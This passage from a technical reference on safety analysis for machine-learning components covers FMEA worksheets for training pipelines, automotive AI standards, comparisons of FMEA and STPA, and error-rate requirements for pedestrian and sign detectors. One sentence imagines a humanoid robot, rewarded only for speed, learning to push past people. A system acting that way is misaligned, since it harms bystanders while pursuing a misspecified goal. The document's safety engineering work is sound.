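| Severity | 10 | 10 |
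| Occurrence | 5 | 4 |
| Detection | 8 | 7 |
| RPN | 400 | 280 |
| Action | Count deleted scenes by weather; mark the gaps and keep the scenes | Separate the sets by place; search for near-identical images |
| Owner | Head of data | Head of testing |

In the preprocessing row, each training scene combines a camera image with a distance reading from lidar, a sensor that times laser pulses. Lidar performs poorly in heavy rain, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), so rainy scenes are more likely to lack a reading. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 scenes are rainy, and that the reading is missing from 40 percent of these but from only 2 percent of the dry ones. The script drops every scene without a reading, which leaves 3,000 rainy scenes and reduces their share of the data from 5 percent to about 3.

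The detector now has fewer rainy scenes to learn from. If the team cleans its test data with the same script, the test also loses the scenes with the worst rain, and the measured miss rate is too low. The row therefore has a detection score of 8. A standard cleaning procedure does not help if it deletes incomplete scenes, but counting deletions by weather would reveal the problem immediately.

The mistake in the validation row is easy to make with video. A camera that takes ten images a second records 80 nearly identical images of a pedestrian who crosses the road in eight seconds. If the team randomly assigns four-fifths of all images to training and the rest to testing, about 64 of the 80 go into the training set and 16 into the test set. No image appears in both sets, but the 16 test images are nearly identical to images the detector was trained on.

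This has happened with public data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two driving data sets in which the same places often appear in both the training and the test data. When researchers separated the training and test data by location, the measured performance of networks that draw road maps dropped significantly. They also warned that earlier conclusions about which designs work best may be misleading. Because the research compares results with and without this separation, it is direct evidence for one of the template's controls. The control improved the estimate of the error rate but did not make the networks any better.

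A control can also work perfectly and enforce the wrong requirement. The same paper's case study describes a useful check that rejects a set of 11,000 images because only 9,500 have labels. Another check rejects any labelled pedestrian who is more than 70 percent hidden. A detector trained on data that passed this check would have no labelled examples of people who are almost entirely hidden, although a car may well meet them between parked vans.

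### Scoring a process that makes one product

In a factory, an occurrence score reflects the share of parts that a fault affects. When the process makes a single network, it isn't obvious what to count. If labellers get 1 image in 400 wrong, occurrence per image is 5 in the traditional table. But every training set of 100,000 images will then contain about 250 wrong labels, so occurrence per release is 10. Neither score measures how many pedestrians the detector will miss as a result. Errors scattered at random may do little harm, but if all 250 are wheelchair users labelled as cyclists, the detector will probably learn to make the same mistake.

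Hospitals can avoid this difficulty when they analyse how they use a model, because each patient is a new run of the process. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) presents a process FMEA of a clinical workflow with an AI step. Occurrence ranges from below 0.01 percent to above 5 percent. Detection is the probability that a failure goes unnoticed, and ranges from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

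Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, also found the traditional scores ambiguous for machine-learning development and wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection. Clearer criteria should make different teams' worksheets easier to compare. But a team would still have to measure how many missed pedestrians a given labelling error causes, for instance by training the detector with and without the error.

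Schmitt and colleagues also added two steps to the original eleven. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. In the 2025 version, the team defined the problem while requesting data and had to take its severity scores from a hazard analysis done elsewhere.

The other addition, Step 5, covers constructing ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the set of answers that training treats as correct, such as the boxes people draw around pedestrians in images. The 2025 version had no step for making these answers, although it mentioned cleaning up labels under preprocessing. A reward signal is the score from which a system learns by trial and error. If a humanoid robot earned points only for reaching its destination quickly, it might learn to push past people on the way. Pereira and Thomas had included this sort of faulty objective in their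 list. Schmitt and colleagues illustrate both new steps with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

### What the standards require

Torc designed the worksheet to fill what it saw as a gap in the standards, which require safe machine learning but give little guidance on how to achieve it. Of the car industry's two main standards, ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers those caused by functional insufficiencies, such as when a working detector misses someone in the rain. An annex of ISO 21448 calls for an analysis of offline training, which takes place before the network goes into cars.

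UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products. It centres on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Among other things, developers must use acceptable data for training and testing, show that the component is acceptably robust to variation in the data, and give evidence of rigour in their tools. As Torc reads them, neither UL 4600 nor ISO 21448 prescribes a technique for the whole pipeline.

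ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but not ISO 21448, to a model that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery, on the grounds that this system has no complex sensors.

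ISO deliberately left the method open because, as its introduction explains, AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers must instead make a case for each project. They must also analyse the safety of their data sets, and can choose from several methods. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* compares four. It recommends guide words and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions, for finding broad hazards early, and fault trees and FMEA for more detailed work later. For the AI model itself, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* adds event trees and Bayesian networks to the list.

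This freedom lets engineers match the method to the problem, but two companies can follow ISO/PAS 8800 and produce evidence that an outsider can't easily compare. A standard template would make comparison easier, but the companies using it would all tend to miss whatever it left out. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* warns that FMEA may miss interactions between failures. That matters for a training pipeline, where a poor decision about requirements may do no visible harm until the network is in service.

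ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't cover hazard analysis at the vehicle level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the standard assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component, and that this assumption doesn't hold for level 3 cars. A process worksheet can't supply that error rate either.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, comes closest to prescribing Torc's approach, and it applies to all industries. It has a clause on process FMEA for the offline training of AI, but the clause is at most a page long. It is also a technical report, and the certification firm Nemko Digital explains that such reports offer guidance without mandatory requirements.

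A planned successor, TS 22440, will go further. Its first part is to contain requirements on processes, methods and techniques, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from the German standards institute. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples, and the comment period for a draft of it closed in April 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as current. SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) contains binding requirements and covers process FMEA, but it is a general standard for any product, process or software.

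Schmitt and colleagues map the parts of their worksheet to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, TR 5469, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, an automated driving specification with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800. This helps an assessor find the evidence for each requirement, but it is not evidence that the controls make a detector miss fewer people.

### From a better process to fewer missed pedestrians

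In the webinar, Schmitt summed up the method by saying that a quality process will give a quality model. A hose factory can test this claim by changing one machine setting and counting the leaks in the next few thousand hoses. A car maker releases far fewer networks, and each new one usually differs from the last in its data, its design and the software around it. If the miss rate falls, it is hard to tell how much the worksheet contributed.

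Torc's 2025 paper left a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work. In the webinar, Schmitt called the paper "really conceptual" and said that Torc had been trying the method on one of its models for several months. A year later, Schmitt and colleagues described the ML FMEA as "proven". They list as contributions the new steps and scoring criteria, the links to standards, and lessons from several industries, but not a measured fall in failures on the road or in tests.

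Most of the 2025 authors also worked for a company that has to convince others its trucks are safe, and Seifert had worked there until about a year before the webinar. Their experience helps in designing a worksheet, but evidence that the worksheet works would be more convincing from people with no stake in it. An independent group could, for example, give several teams the same driving data with deliberate mistakes, such as wrong labels and duplicate drives. Half the teams would use the worksheet, and the group would then compare the detectors' miss rates on new road data.

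Torc's presenters described the worksheet as one part of a safety case, which has to establish both that the detector performs well and that a sound process produced it. Tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads provide evidence of performance, while the worksheet provides evidence about the process. One panellist, speaking as a safety assessor, objected to using the worksheet without a formal hazard analysis.

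The worksheet also does not determine how strict the controls need to be. A panellist said a team must work this out from the safety target for the whole system, and suggested starting from ten failures per billion hours to decide how reliable the checks on a set of images must be. But ISO 26262 uses that figure for random hardware failures, whereas a wrong label causes a systematic failure. There is also no simple conversion from failures per hour to errors per image.

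The safety-case argument is strongest where the process evidence supports a test result. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in a test, an assessor will want to know whether the test images came from the same drives as the training images, and can find the answer in a well-kept validation row. The argument is weaker for failures too rare to show up in tests. For those failures, the safety case has to rely more on the process, so it matters a great deal how much the controls reduce failures.

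The worksheet may also help after a failure. In the webinar, Krzysztof Pennar of Torc described teams that respond to a failure by planning to improve the training data, when the images may have been fine and the labels systematically wrong. Collecting more images and labelling them the same way would repeat the error, whereas a team that reviewed the pipeline step by step might find it.

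## What studies of analysts show about the method

Two engineers can analyse the same car with the same FMEA worksheet and list different failures, or list the same failures and score them differently. To find out how much this matters, researchers have compared different people's scores for the same failures. They have also compared FMEA with other methods, especially systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They mostly studied conventional systems or hospital treatments, not learned components.

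### Hazards without a failed part

Whereas FMEA starts with the parts, STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts with the outcomes to avoid and asks which commands could bring them about. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe the usual steps. For a car that brakes automatically, they would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury to a person or damage to the car.
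2. The analyst identifies hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One is a car approaching an obstacle too fast to stop.
3. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. Here the driver and the software both command the brakes, and sensors report speed and obstacles.
4. For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, if it is given at all, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
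5. The analyst works out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could arise, and derives safety requirements from them.

This approach can find hazards in which every part meets its specification. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analyses a forward collision avoidance system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver responds in time, the system resets. Suppose the software in such a system counts any press of the brake pedal as a response, and a startled driver presses it too gently. The pedal sensor correctly reports the press, the software resets as specified, and the brakes apply the pressure the driver asked for, but the car still hits the obstacle.

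In an item-by-item FMEA, a team would ask how the sensor, the software and the brakes could each fail, and its table would have no row for this crash. An STPA analyst would ask when a reset could be dangerous, and one answer is "when the driver is braking too gently". The difference depends partly on how a team words the functions. An FMEA team could find the same problem if it defined the software's function as preventing the collision, not just resetting when the driver brakes.

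An analyst who asks the right question can still answer it wrongly, however. In the STPA of this system, the analyst considered an unsafe reset signal but rated its consequences negligible, because automatic braking would prevent the collision if everything was working. That reasoning fails when the reset has turned off automatic braking.

### Side-by-side comparisons

In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, one researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, with 20 years of experience in industry, then applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the first researcher's results. The two analyses took roughly the same time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. According to the paper's matching table, both methods found 11 of the 30, only STPA found another 11, and only FMEA found the other 8. (The paper's text gives the overlap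 as 13 because it counts FMEA rows, and two STPA hazards correspond to two rows each.) FMEA alone would therefore have missed more than a third of the 30 hazards, and STPA alone more than a quarter.

The two analysts found similar types of hazard. Two of the hazards found only with STPA involved interactions between components, compared with none of those found only with FMEA. Neither analyst recorded a hazard caused by human error. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA also ranked the risks. But only one analyst used each method, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person. Two people using FMEA might also have agreed on only a third of the hazards.

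Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, reduced this problem by having several groups use each method. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and trained them in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The groups listed safety requirements for the software, such as keeping train doors closed while the train is moving.

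| Method | Share of all listed requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

On these averages, STPA produced about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA and took about 23 percent more time. Both differences were statistically significant, although there were only three group reports per method.

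Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of correct answers found, but they divide by the total number of requirements the three methods produced. The three averages add up to exactly 100 percent, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the total counts duplicates separately. The column therefore shows which method produced the most requirements, but it doesn't measure how complete any method's list was.

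The students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might do better with the method they use every day. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had also developed software for STPA, although the students worked on paper. Sulaman and colleagues say they did their own comparison partly because people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

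Neither study included a learned component. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on risk methods for industrial systems. They found it still unclear whether existing methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven systems, and they call the reliability analysis of AI an entirely open question.

### Extending STPA to learned components

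Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with learned components, most often road vehicles. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. All 31 used diagrams that showed each component as a single block. An analyst using such a diagram can record that a detector misses a pedestrian, but the diagram omits the choices about data and training that may have caused the miss.

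Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the control structure and divides the neural network into its layers. They tried it on an automatic braking system trained with a reward signal (reinforcement learning). Ordinary STPA can identify one unsafe control action, in which the learned component does not send the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA traces this to possible mistakes by developers, such as a reward that leaves out a secondary goal or badly chosen training settings. It also covers faults within the network. A layer that processes images may extract too little information, or the network may compute the wrong value for its best action. The remedies include more varied training data and additional reward signals.

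The entries about developers are more useful because a team can check a reward before training begins. Pereira and Thomas's list of hazards and the later version of Torc's worksheet also cover faulty rewards, so STPA isn't the only way to find them. The entries about layers are harder to act on because a layer's settings are only "wrong" if different ones would make the car miss fewer obstacles, and engineers have to find that out by experiment.

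Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA only "partial", but they also rated DeepSTPA as more costly and difficult. These ratings are their own judgements, and they acknowledge that the first result is unsurprising, since a diagram with more commands gives an analyst more commands to question. They compared DeepSTPA only with an earlier STPA of automatic braking, so the case study does not show whether DeepSTPA finds more than an FMEA would.

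### Practitioners' first impressions

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed for about ten minutes how they might apply the method to a system they knew.

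The analysts strongly agreed that both FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure. Some already used exercises similar to FMEA. They could readily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds worse to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that they could list them all. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people stand to lose, whereas FMEA did not prompt the analysts to think about how people interact with the system.

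One researcher explained that a large model's functions are hard to separate because they are spread throughout the network. Another said that a concern could be serious even if nobody knew whether it was 10 or 90 percent likely. That uncertainty makes it hard to give an occurrence score. Participants also wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. This last problem is smaller for a car's pedestrian detector, which has a fixed task and a stated operational design domain, but the other two remain.

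Many of the obstacles had little to do with the methods. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and risk analysis could delay a launch. One manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it.

The participants were not safety engineers and did not carry out a full analysis, so the interviews are evidence about whether companies would adopt the methods, not about how well the methods find failures. Rismani and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Martelaro and others interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

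### Agreement on scores

Some of the most detailed figures on how much scores differ between people come from radiotherapy. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British centre scored 34 failure modes in lung treatment. For half of them, scores for severity, occurrence or detection varied by more than 5 points on the ten-point scale. When the staff met to agree on final scores, they also removed two failure modes and added four.

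These differences can determine whether a team acts at all. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff at two hospitals scored the failure modes of another radiation treatment. One person's highest risk priority number was 90 and another's was 420, although not everyone scored every failure mode. Using the common threshold of 100 for taking action, the first person would not have acted on any failure mode.

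Averaging analysts' scores hides their disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, one group's individual risk priority numbers went as high as 320, but its highest average was 207. Discussion can also hide disagreement. For *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures separately, and the team then settled the differences without formally recording them. Readers see only the agreed scores, so they can't tell how far apart the original ones were.

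Detection seems to be the hardest score to agree on. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, specialists from several institutions found it harder to agree on detection than on severity or occurrence, even after discussion. One reason may be that their institutions carry out different checks. A high detection score means that a failure is hard to detect, which is easy to forget. Rismani and colleagues and Sulaman and colleagues both reverse the scale when they introduce it, although Sulaman and colleagues use it correctly in their worked example.

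If engineers disagreed about the braking car's pedestrian detector as much as these hospital staff did about their scores, the detector's priority would depend on who attended the meeting. Engineers could also agree on a wrong score. For example, five engineers who had all seen the same daytime test results might all give the detector an occurrence score far too low for night driving.

### Language models as drafters

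FMEA takes time that staff often don't have. During a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics but completed only 8 analyses, and dropped 7 of the other topics for lack of time. A language model could help by drafting the worksheet for people to correct.

In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review several attempts to use AI in FMEA. In case studies of products such as electric scooters and car seats, ChatGPT identified accurate failure modes, including some that human analysts had missed. Its severity, occurrence and detection scores were inconsistent, so the review describes having the model draft the failure modes and experts check and prioritise them. Another project used several GPT models and Gemini and reported significant gains in speed,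 accuracy and reliability over conventional methods.

New failure modes are a good sign, but they don't show how much a draft leaves out. A model might add three failures that the experts missed and omit ten that they would have found. The review gives no rates of omitted or incorrect rows for these projects. It reports precision and recall between about 87 and 93 percent for an older approach, in which researchers trained models on 1,532 recorded failures to predict risk scores. These figures measure how well the models reproduced existing assessments, so any bias in those assessments would carry over.

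*Chat-of-Thought* (2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents play different specialists and write an FMEA together. This follows the usual advice to form a team from different departments. But agents that run on the same underlying model may have the same knowledge gaps, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between people with different experience.

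Usability inspection, in which reviewers look for design problems in software, gives a rough idea of what the missing error rates might be. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), human inspectors found 57 percent of the defects, Gemini 43 percent and ChatGPT 41 percent. About 8 percent of the problems the inspectors reported were false alarms, compared with 17 to 18 percent for the models. Together, the inspectors and Gemini found 84 percent, so Gemini found almost two-thirds of the defects the inspectors missed.

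Models have improved considerably since then, so the individual figures are probably out of date. The benefit of combining people and models may well carry over to FMEA, but the task is different. A reviewer can see a confusing button on the screen, whereas a design document may contain nothing suggesting that a detector misses people in reflective jackets. A direct test would give a model and an experienced team the same documents, then have other experts judge every row without knowing who wrote it.

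### Listed failures and later accidents

Studies of analysts can measure how many of the known hazards a method covers, how consistently people score them and how long the work takes. But the list of known hazards usually comes from the analysts themselves, so a failure that none of them thinks of is missing from the total too. Counting hazards also gives a trivial hazard the same weight as a fatal one.

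Researchers need records from actual use to check whether analysts list the failures that later happen. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two hospital teams' analyses of antibiotic treatment with the hospital trust's incident reports. For a pedestrian detector, the equivalent would be records of crashes and near misses on the road.

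## Deriving a component's permitted error rate from a system target

An analyst with a worksheet estimates how often a component fails. Engineers can also start from the accident rate they will accept and calculate how often the component may fail. They still have to test whether a particular network meets that requirement.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, give a deliberately simple example. A car travels at constant speed along a single-lane road and must brake for stationary objects, and the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. If traffic data show less than one object per 100 km, the car will encounter fewer than 1,000 objects over that distance. It therefore meets the target if it fails to brake for fewer than 1 object in 1,000. The object rate and the braking failure rate are both estimates.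 If each limit holds with 97.5 percent confidence, the conclusion holds with at least 95 percent, because the two 2.5 percent chances of error add up to at most 5 percent.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) applies similar reasoning to motorways, using recorded traffic to estimate how often a missed vehicle would matter. For severe accidents to be as rare as they are with human drivers, severe misses must be rarer than 1 in 10,000.

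### Six images out of twelve

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of KBR, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, continues the calculation down to the level of individual images. In the paper's example, a neural network searches images from a taxiing aircraft's forward-facing camera for no-entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if the software confirms a sign. Because pilots are supposed to see these signs anyway, the warning is a backup, and its failure counts as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours.

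The top event of Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the warning. An OR gate joins its possible causes, which include a fault in the cockpit warning system, a random hardware failure and a failure of the learned component to confirm a sign. The probabilities of rare events under an OR gate roughly add up, so engineers can divide the permitted total among them. An earlier analysis of the same system allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to missed signs, then halved this because a flight involves two signs on average. Pai keeps the resulting target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

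The system has little time to meet it. It must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and braking takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network analyses 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

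P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images contain the misses. For seven misses there are 792 ways.

The sum reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network has to detect the sign in at least 90 percent of the test images that show one. At 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the target, so with voting over 12 images the component seems to miss about one sign in 20,000.

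The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the voting rule. The limit would be about 0.087 if the software required seven detections and about 0.177 if it required five. The earlier analysis used a different probability distribution and set the rule at five detections with a limit of 0.19. In Pai's formula, that combination fails for about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections also makes it more likely that false detections will trigger a false warning. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

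Another of Pai's requirements is hard to reconcile with the rest. It limits the share of misses in any set of 12 images to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses exceed the limit. If the images are independent, a network that misses exactly 10 percent of them will have three or more misses on about one sign in nine. It would therefore often break this limit while meeting the others.

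### The 26,393 samples

A test gives the share of images missed in the test, which may differ from the true miss rate. To decide how many samples are enough, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of a large difference between the two:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The required number of samples is ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393. If the network misses 10 percent of these samples, its true miss rate is below 11.2 percent with at least 99.9 percent confidence.

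The inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more data than most cases need. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 6,800 samples at a miss rate of 10 percent. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples required with either method.

Both methods require independent samples from representative conditions. A team could record 26,393 images in about 2,200 approaches to a sign, but the 12 or so images from each approach would look much alike, like the frames in the video of the crossing pedestrian. The team would have to use one image from each of 26,393 approaches to be sure the samples were independent.

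### When misses come together

The same resemblance between images makes the voting formula unreliable. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably still hide it a tenth of a second later. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated" and calls the usual assumption of independence unrealistic.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent but defends the assumption on two grounds. First, random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong, so requirements derived from random misses would meet the target "by construction". Second, the assumption is used only to set the requirements. Engineers must then verify the component with real, correlated sequences of images, and the requirements they check must include the original target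 of 2 in 10,000.

The first argument does not hold for the per-image limit. Suppose a network detects nine out of ten signs in every image of them and the tenth in none. Its miss rate per image is 10 percent, as required, yet the system fails to confirm one sign in ten. The second argument is sound, but it means that only a test of whole approaches protects the pilots. Even with no failures, such a test would need about 15,000 approaches to show with 95 percent confidence that the component meets the target.

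The table below contains calculations made for this reference, not results from Pai's paper. The miss rate per image is 10 percent in every row, and only the relation between misses differs.

| Relation between misses of the same sign | Probability of 7 or more misses in 12 | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Another miss follows 19% of misses | 0.0004 | About 2 times |
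| Another miss follows 50% of misses | 0.011 | About 50 times |
| Correlation of 0.1 between all 12 images | 0.008 | About 40 times |
| All 12 images missed, or none | 0.1 | 500 times |

The second and third rows use a model from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), in which the outcome of each run depends only on the one before. The fourth uses the beta-binomial distribution described in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*. In this model, each sign has its own miss rate, low for a clean sign in daylight and high for a dirty one in glare. The rates follow a beta distribution, here with parameters 0.9 and 8.1, which give an average of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.1. A miss in one image raises the probability of a miss in any other image of that sign from 10 to 19 percent.

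Neighbouring images are equally correlated in the second and fourth rows, but the failure probability is about 20 times higher in the fourth because the difficulty lasts for the whole approach. With correlation that lasts this long, the network could be allowed to miss only about 0.9 percent of images, compared with 12.4 percent if misses were independent. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, so a team would have to measure the correlation for its own network and airports. It could easily be higher for a fixed sign that the camera sees for just over a second.

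Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, so they don't need to know the correlation. Their car brakes as soon as it detects an object in one image, so it hits the object only if it misses it in every image. The probability of missing it in every image can't exceed the miss rate in the best single image. This bound is safe, but it ignores any benefit from the additional images. The same assumption would limit the sign detector to about 1 miss in 8,600 images, because misses would always come in groups of seven, just enough to defeat the vote.

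A requirement can also target the pattern of misses that causes the harm. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety-case template that uses these "hazardous misperception patterns" to connect claims about the vehicle to claims about its perception. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software remembers detected objects and drops one only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10 percent of images and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 14 images in a given series would be 1 in 100 trillion. With the same 10 percent miss rate, but with half of all misses followed by another, the chance would be about 1 in 80,000.

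Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support limiting the length of gaps between detections. When a simulated car followed another vehicle, raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75 percent. Gap length had a much greater effect, and a car that often missed the vehicle could still avoid a collision if each gap was short.

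### Giving software a failure probability

Pai departs from conventional practice by putting the learned component in a fault tree. In civil aviation, engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware but not for software. The more serious the effect of a software failure, the more rigorously they must develop and check the program. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, states that this rigour does not imply a failure rate. Pai follows the convention for ordinary software, so the tree omits programming errors in the warning and braking logic.

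Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the convention is right. They object to the assumption that a program is equally likely to succeed on every run, since its chance of success may depend on what it has stored and on its changing surroundings. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. It would work 65,535 times, which would look like strong statistical evidence of reliability, and then be certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without a fault and fail on the next leap day.

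Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) made the opposing argument about ordinary software. Like the pedestrian detector, a program is either right or wrong for a given input, but its errors occur at random because its inputs do. Pai applies this to a trained network with the same sum of P(c) × m(c), except that each c is now a single image and each m is either 0 or 1. Pai proves that this sum equals the network's generalisation error, which is the expected share of wrong answers on new data. The ordinary miss rate on a representative test set therefore estimates the number required for the fault tree.

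The example of the counter applies less to Pai's network, which stores nothing between images. The leap-day example still applies, because a test without foggy mornings gives no information about how the network performs in fog. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, reply that leaving out certain dates is a textbook sampling mistake and no reason to abandon statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that the examples violate the conditions of the model they are meant to refute. They are right about dates, which a tester can list in full, but representative sampling is much harder for a sign detector because nobody can list every scene that a camera might record at an airport.

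Littlewood and Strigini also explain when it is reasonable to treat runs as independent with a constant failure probability. A nuclear reactor's protection system may have to act only once a year, and each demand has little to do with the next. The software-based protection system at the Sizewell B reactor had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this. For the aircraft, a whole approach to a sign is much more like such a demand than a single image is. But repeated approaches are not independent if the aircraft passes the same badly lit sign every night.

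A meaningful failure probability can be too small to test. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. At ten inputs a second, the system is permitted to fail on fewer than 3 inputs in a million billion, and one copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody can demonstrate such extreme reliability before a system enters service. The sign detector's target is feasible only because the pilots also look for the signs.

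### From missed objects to injuries

An automated car has no driver watching the road, and it faces many hazards besides a missed sign. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, describes how BMW derived and checked safety targets for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The paper's examples are simplified and do not use BMW's real numbers.

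Werling and colleagues divide failures much as Pai does. They use the ISO 26262 development process to control programming errors and assign probabilities to perception limitations. ISO 26262 expects engineers to fix every error they find, but they cannot do this for perception.

The overall target is to injure people less often than human drivers do in the same conditions, by some safety factor. In the example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. BMW's engineers divide the permitted risk among hazardous scenarios. For each scenario they multiply the exposure, the failure rate or probability, the probability that a failure leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. The units depend on whether the system acts on demand or continuously:

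| | On demand | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Another car suddenly cuts in | The car follows a truck |
| Exposure | Occasions per hour | Share of driving time |
| Failure | Probability per occasion | Failures per hour |
| Estimate from tests | (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2) | (failures + 1) ÷ hours |
| Result without failures | 1,000 trials: about 0.001 | 2,000 hours: 0.0005 per hour |

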